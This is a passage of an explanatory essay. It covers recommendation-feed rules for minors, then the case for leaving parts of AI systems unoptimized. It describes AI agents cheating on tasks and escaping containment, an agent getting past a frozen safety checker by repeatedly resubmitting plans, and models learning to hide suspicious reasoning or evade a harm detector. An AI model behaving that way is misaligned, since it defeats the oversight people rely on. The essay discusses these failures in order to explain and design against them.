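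New York's law depends on rules from the state's attorney general, who proposed a set in September 2025. Companies have to comply 180 days after the rules are final.

### Australia: ask everyone

On 8 September 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to give all social media users, not only minors, a choice of default feed. *Australian social media users to be offered choice to opt out* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that platforms would have to notify new and existing users that they can opt in to personalized recommendations or see only the people they have chosen to follow. The plan needs legislation to become binding.

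If every user is asked and answers, neither the government nor the company chooses for them. Lawmakers would still have to decide what happens to users who ignore the notification. Keeping them on the ranked feed would make the plan work much like the Meta judgment, while moving them to the plain feed would make it work more like the laws in California and New York. The app could also stay locked until the user answers, which would get an answer from everyone, but some would answer without much thought.

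Hutchinson thinks the plan could be the largest test yet of social media without recommendation algorithms. It would produce better evidence if the government required platforms to show the two options in random order and to publish how many people chose each.

| Rule | Users | Feed if nobody acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 38 | Everyone on the largest platforms | The company's choice, usually ranked | In force |
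| Meta judgment | Under-18s in participating states and territories | Ranked | In force, with the option now available |
| California, SB 976 | Under-18s | No personal recommendations | Passed in 2024 and contested in court; age checks due from January 2027 |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No personal recommendations | Passed in 2024; duties begin 180 days after final rules |
| Australia | All users | Depends on the final law | Government plan |

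### Why a company does not want to go first

If only one company drops its ranking, its users may move to a rival that keeps one. The invented figures below show the average minutes a day that a teenager spends on two competing apps.

| | App A | App B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both apps rank their feeds | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Only A switches to a plain feed | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| Both switch | 52 | 52 | 104 |

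If A switches alone, it loses 15 minutes of the teenager's day, but 10 of those go to B and the teenager gets back only five. If both switch, A loses eight minutes and the teenager gets back 16. A's managers might accept losing eight minutes but not 15.

But they can't reach the better outcome by themselves. Whatever B does, A gets more use by keeping its ranking: 60 minutes instead of 45 if B also ranks, and 70 instead of 52 if B does not. B is in the same position, so both keep ranking unless something binds them both to stop.

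Meta makes this argument about its own settlement, saying that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. It gives no figures for how much time they shift, and it has an interest in seeing its competitors restricted. Kelly Stonelake, a former Meta employee and whistleblower, told Bansal and Hendrix that the terms could give Meta leverage over its rivals, but she agreed that the industry needs a common standard.

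### How the judgment ties Meta's limits to its rivals

The judgment makes some of Meta's duties stricter if Snap, TikTok and YouTube take on equivalent ones.

| Duty | Now | If the rivals join |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram | One hour on each app |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| How long these duties last | Five years | Ten years |

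The stricter daily limit affects teenagers who spend most of their time on either Facebook or Instagram. By Meta's description, a teenager who divides her time evenly between the two could use them for two hours a day under either version. The night block grows from six hours to nine, which affects everyone who uses the apps late in the evening or before school.

Bansal and Hendrix describe three ways for a rival to meet the condition. It can enter a similar settlement, become subject to state or federal law with equivalent duties, or comply voluntarily and let someone verify its compliance. A new federal law could therefore trigger Meta's stricter limits without further negotiation with the company.

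A successful new app could undo the arrangement. An app counts as a new competitor if it works like the existing ones, has at least 5 million teenage users and keeps them on it for at least 30 minutes a day over four consecutive months. The condition that the whole industry adopt limits could then go unmet until the newcomer accepted similar ones. This protects Meta from losing users to an unrestricted app, but teenagers could lose protection because of a company that was not part of the deal.

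The last 30% or so of Meta's settlement, about $5.3 billion, also depends on its rivals. Meta has to pay it only if YouTube and TikTok adopt matching restrictions and make matching payments. The states therefore have a strong financial reason to pursue both companies. Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the price could also put the two companies off.

Under another clause, if a state later gives a rival a more favourable settlement of comparable claims, it must adjust Meta's terms to match. This could weaken the arrangement, because a lenient deal with one competitor would also loosen Meta's duties in that state. Under a further clause, if Meta accepts stricter terms in one state, every participating state gets them within 30 days.

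Meta has to provide the option of a plain feed even if every rival refuses to join. The company probably found this easier to accept than the time limits, because only teenagers and parents who choose the plain feed will use it, while the limits apply to every teenager by default.

An industry-wide rule still leaves companies with a reason to weaken their plain feeds. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that Meta sells young people's attention to advertisers, so its business is meant to work by holding their attention. In the invented example, even if both apps switched, each would gain by secretly making its plain feed slightly more absorbing. The rule therefore needs auditors at every company it covers.

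### Objections from free speech

American companies argue that ordering posts is a form of speech, like a newspaper's choice of what to put on its front page, and that the First Amendment protects it. Meta makes this kind of argument against SB 976, and adds that its services let billions of people discuss politics, health and other matters of public concern.

The US Supreme Court gave the argument some support in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). It treated a platform's choice of which posts to show as protected expression when the platform applies its own content standards. But it left open the case of an algorithm that responds only to what users do online, and a formula that adds up predicted likes and replies comes close to that. Most feeds combine such a formula with rules against abuse or misinformation, so a court would have to examine how each one works.

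A rule that requires a plain option also interferes less than a ban on ranking, because the platform can still publish its ranked feed and recommend it to everyone. The newspaper comparison is weaker here too, because a reader who picks the plain feed has already chosen whose posts to see. Companies can reply that the government is still forcing them to publish a product they would not have chosen. That objection is stronger against the California and New York laws, which take the ranked feed away from minors until a parent agrees.

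The Meta judgment doesn't resolve the question. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta had in effect admitted that the law can regulate platform design. That seems too strong, because companies often agree in a settlement to things a legislature might not be able to impose, and as Calvert notes, both sides compromise.

### Objections from user choice

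Others object that people should be free to use a ranked feed if they like it. Offering a plain feed as an option respects that freedom, and a saved setting gives users more control. The objection applies mainly to rules that make the plain feed the default for minors. Under such a rule, a 17-year-old in New York who wanted recommendations would need a parent's permission. There is limited evidence that this would help her, since chronological feeds in the experiments on adults reduced time on the platforms but did not clearly improve wellbeing.

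Supporters of such a default can answer that somebody has to choose one, and that a company paid for attention is poorly suited to do it. That is a good argument for taking the decision away from the company, but a weaker one for making the plain feed the default, since asking each user, as Australia proposes, would address the same concern just as well.

Rules that apply only to minors have another drawback, because a platform may need to analyse or check adults as well to work out who is a minor. A plain feed that anyone can choose needs no age check. EPIC considers age checks useful in some cases but warns that they require personal data, and the settlement limits how much Meta may collect for this purpose.

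EPIC also proposes a default under which platforms could order any user's feed by preferences the user has stated, such as accounts and topics, but could use behavioural data only for adults who opt in. By default, someone who asked for more posts about football would get them, but stopping at a fight while scrolling would not bring up more fights. The feed would still be personalized, but without the least reliable signals, and the platform might lose fewer users than it would with a chronological feed. This default would be harder to audit, because anyone can see whether a feed is in chronological order, but only an inspector with access to the code and data can tell whether the platform has used a pause in someone's scrolling.

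## Deciding whether unoptimized parts belong in a safe AI system

The rules in the previous section concern social media feeds, but builders of most other AI systems decide for themselves which parts to optimize. Mistakes matter more when a system can act, because a bad objective can make an agent delete files or send money, not just show people the wrong posts as a feed would. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "action amplification", meaning that once a model can use tools, a small misreading can change data or start a process that nobody can reverse.

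### Less damage and fewer surprises

The main argument for restraint is that no one can write down everything that matters. Taylor et al. (2016) named the problem of building systems that optimize only as much as a task requires *mild optimization*. Designers of chess programs already do something similar when they limit how many moves ahead the program searches. They want the program to challenge the player without beating them too easily. That goal is hard to express as an objective, but limiting the search has roughly the same effect.

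Taylor and her co-authors also observed that many AI systems were mild only because they were weak. That protection shrinks as models improve. In September 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents had cheated on tasks and escaped their containment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hypothesized in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that the cause was training by trial and error, which produces systems that search for whatever earned rewards. In his account, larger models with more training search better, so they are more likely to find the flaws in an objective.

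*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance where further optimization becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit set on principle. But for the same reason, a builder can't know whether a particular limit is low enough. The practical answer is to start with a low limit and raise it as long as results on an independent check keep improving, which works only if early mistakes are reversible.

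*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which researchers can enforce strong guarantees about an AI's objective. Even so, some objectives that satisfy the guarantees lead to catastrophe, though the paper does not show that such objectives are likely. It suggests quantilizers as one way forward, because a maximizer might try to prevent people from correcting it.

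Unoptimized parts are also easier to predict. A fixed sequence of 40 exercises has one path, which a teacher can read in an afternoon. A program that picks one of three difficulty levels at each of 40 steps has 3⁴⁰ possible paths, about 12 billion billion, so testers can only sample them. A predictable part can still be bad, but people have a better chance of noticing the problem before students use it.

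### Measures that training never touches

Another reason to leave something unoptimized is to have a reliable way to judge everything else. Machine-learning developers do this with a *held-out test set*, examples they keep out of training.

Suppose a company has 1,200 history essays with teachers' marks and wants a model that marks essays the same way. It trains the model on 1,000 of them and sets aside 200. The table gives invented figures for how often the model agrees with the teachers.

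| Passes through the training essays | Agreement on the 1,000 training essays | Agreement on the 200 held-out essays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 70% |
| 10 | 85% | 79% |
| 50 | 99% | 73% |

After 50 passes, the model has memorized the marks of particular essays, so the middle column no longer measures how well it can mark new ones. The last column still does, because memorizing the other essays can't raise it. The company should stop after about ten passes. Taylor and her co-authors consider this kind of early stopping a makeshift form of mild optimization.

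If the company added the 200 essays to the training data, it would have 20% more data, and the model might improve slightly. But after 50 passes both columns would show 99%, and the company would have no sign that anything was wrong.

A held-out set, like the test cases for the medical alarm, becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose among many versions, so a careful team keeps a second set for the final test. A team whose bonuses depend on a safety measure will also find ways to improve the score, whether or not the system becomes safer.

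AI laboratories try to avoid rewarding or penalizing their models' written reasoning during training, because a model penalized for suspicious-looking reasoning could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning without changing its behavior.

Keeping a measure out of training protects its accuracy but doesn't make it relevant. The public benchmarks in Williams's experiments missed the harmful replies because they did not test the chatbot on the few users it had learned to exploit.

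### The case for a better objective

Some researchers think builders should improve the objective and then pursue it fully. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* that maximizing works well if the objective accounts for what the builder doesn't know.

In his example, people care about five known things and about 100 of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has 1,000 units to spend, and spending x units on something raises it from 0 to √x. An agent that knows only about the five spends 200 units on each, which raises each to about 14 and leaves everything else at 0, including the 100 other things people care about.

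Armstrong then changes the objective to the lowest value among the 105 things that matter. If everything takes the same resources to improve, the agent spreads its budget evenly and raises all 1,005 to about 1. It is maximizing as hard as before, but it behaves cautiously because neglecting anything might ruin the score.

Declining to optimize can also lose value for no benefit. *When Goodharting is optimal* discusses choices where the agent never learns the result. Suppose $100 is in the left box with probability 60% and in the right box otherwise. Always choosing the left box earns $60 on average, while choosing left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time earns only $52 without protecting against anything.

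Stuart Russell's research group takes a related approach, in which the machine keeps learning its objective. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates this with a babysitting robot that has to maximize what the children's mother wants. If she barricades the door to stop the robot taking them to the park, it treats this as evidence about her wishes and stays at home.

Abram Demski replies to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a mixture of slightly wrong objectives is usually another slightly wrong objective. Suppose an agent considers three objectives equally likely. One plan scores 10, 10 and −15 on them, and a safer plan scores 1 on each. The agent picks the first plan because its average score is higher, about 1.7 against 1. This is a disaster if the third objective is the true one.

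Using the lowest score instead of the average would solve this example, and Armstrong suggests much the same. But this works only if the true objective is on the list. Armstrong also concedes that his method doesn't really handle people who try to exploit the system. Demski thinks a system facing adversaries needs some randomness, as in a quantilizer.

Demski also likes that a quantilizer lets a builder optimize harder as they become surer of the objective. On that view, limiting optimization works well alongside improving the objective. Armstrong's approach seems best where the builder can list nearly everything that might matter, as in scheduling deliveries. It is much less suited to a general assistant that talks to millions of people.

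### Bounded services and a predictor that does not act

In a 2019 report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler disputes the assumption that AI is dangerous because it optimizes strongly. He proposes building many separate services, each with a bounded task, instead of one agent with open-ended goals. He argues that optimizing a system more strongly for a bounded task constrains it more, because doing so removes effort spent on anything else. For example, a route planner that must answer within two seconds has no computing time left for unrelated plans.

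This is right, but most of the safety comes from the limits on the task and the resources provided. If a company gives the route planner a month and asks it to raise profits, optimizing harder no longer keeps its behavior narrow. Drexler accepts that combined services could behave in unexpected ways and that there is no "bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents.

Bengio and his collaborators would optimize very hard for accuracy but exclude one kind of signal. Their first proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the central part of that system, which estimates the probability that a statement is true.

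Developers would train this predictor on a fixed set of data, and the effects of its released predictions could not reward it or influence which version they keep. If developers instead rewarded a bank-run predictor for forecasts that came true, it could score well by publicly predicting runs, because frightened customers would then withdraw their money. With fixed data, frightening customers would not improve its score.

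The data would also separate facts from claims. If a columnist wrote that a bank was failing, the predictor would learn that the columnist wrote this, and would have to estimate separately whether it was true. The aim is to learn from human writing without imitating the writers' goals.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training makes some more likely than others. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

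Those two numbers are invented, and the conclusion depends on their real values. The researchers expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors, and C to be small because no training signal rewards such errors. Both arguments are reasonable, but nobody has yet confirmed them with measurements of a full-scale system. The proof does not cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by missing data, or the safety of agents that use the predictor.

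### Biases and pressure that moves elsewhere

One objection to all these designs is that unoptimized parts have biases too. Time order favours people who post often, and a fixed sequence of exercises favours students who already know the basics. A quantilizer copies the flaws of its trusted distribution, and Taylor and her co-authors say the method's main problem is finding a suitable one. Ordinary choices from the distribution have to be safe, and a random choice from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. That seems feasible for bookkeeping but much harder for inventing a drug, where even the top 1% of ordinary attempts fail.

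The objection is correct, so a builder has to inspect an unoptimized part as carefully as any other. But a fixed bias is easier to deal with than one that changes at every update, because the builder can measure it once and correct for it, for example by limiting posts per account.

Even a perfectly accurate predictor leaves some choices open. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) points out that a prediction can change the outcome it is about. Suppose a student will give up and score 45 on an exam if she is told she will score 45, but will keep working and score 65 if she is told 65. Either prediction would be accurate, so something other than accuracy has to decide between them. Bengio and colleagues want the software around the predictor to make such choices by explicit rules that people can audit.

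Optimization pressure can also move to whatever remains unrestricted. When a feed stops ranking posts, people who want attention can post more often. When a company limits sessions to 30 minutes but still rewards its system for engagement, the system may learn to start more sessions. Taylor and her co-authors give the example of an AI with a penalty for side effects, which might put great effort into stopping bystanders from noticing its work.

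*Mild optimization*, a reference page on the LessWrong forum, concludes that systems should pursue safety measures mildly too. An AI that tries to reduce its measured side effects to exactly zero will search for flaws in the measurement, and it has less reason to do so if it accepts a fairly low level. Before restraining a part, a builder should therefore list who or what will still be optimizing, including users and the company's own staff. After the change, the builder should measure what they do.

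### A restrained part inside an optimized whole

The hardest case is when another part of the same system does the optimizing. Suppose an agent proposes plans, and a frozen safety checker approves or rejects them, wrongly approving only one harmful plan in 200. If the agent can revise and resubmit a rejected harmful plan, the chance that some version is approved grows with every attempt.

| Attempts allowed | Chance that the checker approves a harmful plan |
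|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 300 | 78% |

These figures are accurate only if the checker's errors on different versions are independent. Real versions of a plan resemble each other, which should lower the chance of getting a bad plan past the checker through blind attempts, but an agent that learns from each rejection could do better than chance. In either case the checker is the same, so testing it alone would still give an error rate of one in 200.

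The builder can limit the number of attempts, alert a person after the third rejection, and keep the checker's verdicts out of the agent's training. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that the model only propose actions and that permission to carry them out come from outside the model.

Purely advisory systems have a similar problem. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes that a question-answering system in contact with a persistent world is already an agent whose only actions are pieces of text. According to the critical post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a predictor asked how to cure cancer might describe steps that include building an agent to do it. Whether that is dangerous depends on what people or software do with the answer.

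In April 2026, Bengio told Rob Wiblin, host of an 80,000 Hours podcast, that his group was extending the design to agents. The predictor would estimate the probability that an action achieves the user's goal and meets a safety goal, and the system would use these estimates to choose actions. Bengio expects similar guarantees to hold with modified training. Those guarantees would need to cover the kind of search in the table, because a system that compares thousands of actions will tend to find those whose risk the predictor underestimates.

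Testing individual parts is therefore not enough. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites an evaluation on 750 tasks in which how developers assembled an agent affected its safety more than which model they chose. *AI Safety* (2026) treats a non-agentic predictor as one part of a safe system and adds independent verification and controls on operation. *Mild optimization* advises making each part as safe as possible, then designing the rest as if that part might fail.

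### What restraint costs and where it is wrong

Leaving parts of a system unoptimized often makes it less capable. The critic of Scientist AI predicts that it will always lag behind systems that can explore. A system that only observes can struggle to tell causes from correlations, and acting on the world is a good way to distinguish them. Bengio's rules let developers add the results of real experiments to later training data, so the predictor can still learn from them, but more slowly.

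Companies may not accept even a temporary loss. *From AGI to ASI* predicts that economic pressure will keep pushing AI towards autonomy. Bengio told Wiblin that competition keeps the leading companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Wiblin added that a company moving 20% of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind if the idea failed. Bengio's organization, LawZero, had raised about $35 million, but a full-scale model would cost billions.

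Bengio argues that his design could be more capable as well as more honest, but only a large working version could show whether he is right. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests "compute budgets", which would not put any one company at a disadvantage if they applied to all. In the meantime, companies are most likely to keep restraints that put them at little disadvantage, such as a limit on resubmitted plans.

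Declining to optimize is a mistake for some parts. A detector of harmful content should be as accurate as its makers can get it, because a weaker one misses more of that content. Bengio's predictor is also heavily optimized, and other systems could use it as a safety check.

The builder should avoid rewarding the rest of the system for satisfying the detector. An assistant rewarded whenever the detector flags nothing may learn to be harmless, or it may learn to phrase harmful advice in ways the detector misses. The detector would then be a proxy under optimization pressure, like any other. The builder can still train the detector hard on harmful examples, including ones that use new tricks, while keeping its score out of the assistant's reward.

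### Five questions for each part

A builder can go through a system part by part and ask the same five questions.

| Question | Favours optimizing | Favours holding back |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the proxy? | It has matched the real goal, even at high scores | It matches only in ordinary cases, or nobody knows |
| How bad are its errors, and can anyone reverse them? | Small, and easy to undo | Serious or permanent |
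| Who can game it? | Nobody with much to gain | Users, outsiders or the company itself |
| How much do users differ? | A lot, in ways the system can detect | Little, or in ways they can state themselves |
| Can someone check the result? | Yes, soon and independently | Only after years, or never |

The first two questions interact. Suppose optimizing a part of a teaching program raises the average exam score by g marks if the proxy works and lowers it by h marks if the proxy fails. If p is the chance that the proxy fails, optimizing raises the expected score when (1 − p) × g is greater than p × h, which is the same as p being less than g/(g + h). With a gain of 2 marks and a loss of 6, the builder should optimize if the chance of failure is below 25%.

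A builder can accept more risk when a good check is in place. If teachers would notice the failure after two weeks of a 20-week term and restore the old version, the loss would be about 0.6 marks, and optimizing would be worthwhile up to a 77% chance of failure. If the harm were permanent and as bad as losing 200 marks, the builder should accept no more than about a 1% chance of failure. The probabilities are guesses, but the calculation shows why a mediocre proxy can be fine in one part of a system and unacceptable in another.

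The answers also suggest how to limit optimization. A cap makes sense when the proxy works in ordinary cases but fails at the extremes. Freezing a part makes sense when people need to test it in advance or compare its results over time. Leaving a part unoptimized makes sense when the proxy is poor or personalization would add little, and it is necessary when the builder needs the part as an independent measure.

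### A study assistant, part by part

Suppose a company is building an AI study assistant for secondary schools. It has five parts.

| Part | Available proxy | Main risk | Independent check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise picker | Match between difficulty and skill | A few wasted lessons | Exam without help | Optimize |
| Hints | Tutors' ratings of sample hints | Students stop thinking for themselves | Exam without help | Cap |
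| Essay marker | Agreement with teachers | Unfair marks | Teachers re-mark a random sample | Freeze for the school year |
| Reminders | Return visits | Nagging and lost sleep | Hard to arrange | Leave alone |
| Distress detector | Agreement with counsellors | Missing a student in danger | Counsellors review cases | Optimize hard, then test and lock |

The case for personalization is strongest for the exercise picker. Students differ widely, a wrong choice is easy to correct, and beginners in the Taipei trial gained about 0.2 SD from adaptive exercises. The exam is still only a proxy for learning. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* makes this point about test scores and education in general. Teachers should therefore also look at some students' written work.

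Tutors' ratings are probably reliable for ordinary hints, but a model that optimizes hard for them may learn a style that impresses tutors and does too much of the student's work. The company could have a trusted model write four hints and show the highest-rated one, which makes any bad hint at most four times as likely as if the model wrote only one. It should not use students' ratings to choose the hint, since a student with homework due tomorrow will rate the full answer highest.

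Essay marks need to mean the same thing in March as in October, so the company should not update its AI marker until the summer. But students have a strong reason to game the marker, and leaving it unchanged gives them time to learn, for example, that longer essays score higher. A teacher who re-marks 50 random essays a month can spot such a trick, and the company can fix the flaw in the next version, or sooner if the marks are clearly unfair.

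Reminders don't need a learned model, because each student can choose a time that suits them. A model that learned which messages bring people back would be optimizing for return visits, and the company would be most tempted to misuse it, since it may want to show investors high usage.

The distress detector looks for messages suggesting that a student is in danger. Missing one could do permanent harm. That risk would normally favour restraint, but here it favours optimizing, because a weaker detector misses more of these messages. Suppose students send 100,000 messages a week, and 20 of them signal danger. A detector that catches 90% of those 20 misses two, and one that catches 95% misses one. If both raise 100 false alarms for counsellors to read, the second is clearly better. The company should lock each version after testing it, so that an overnight update can't make it worse.

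The parts can still undermine one another. If the exercise picker counts problems solved with hints as solved, it will choose problems that are too hard for the student to do alone, so it should learn only from unaided answers. If the company trains the hints to raise scores from the essay marker, students will learn to write for the marker's quirks. And if the company rewards the assistant for fewer distress alarms, the assistant may learn to change the subject whenever a student mentions being unhappy.

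The company could also undo all five decisions by launching whichever version brings the most users back. To avoid this, it could instead launch the version whose students score highest on an exam taken without the assistant. Outside teachers could then write a second set of questions that none of the company's teams see, to test whether that version taught students more or only prepared them for the first exam.
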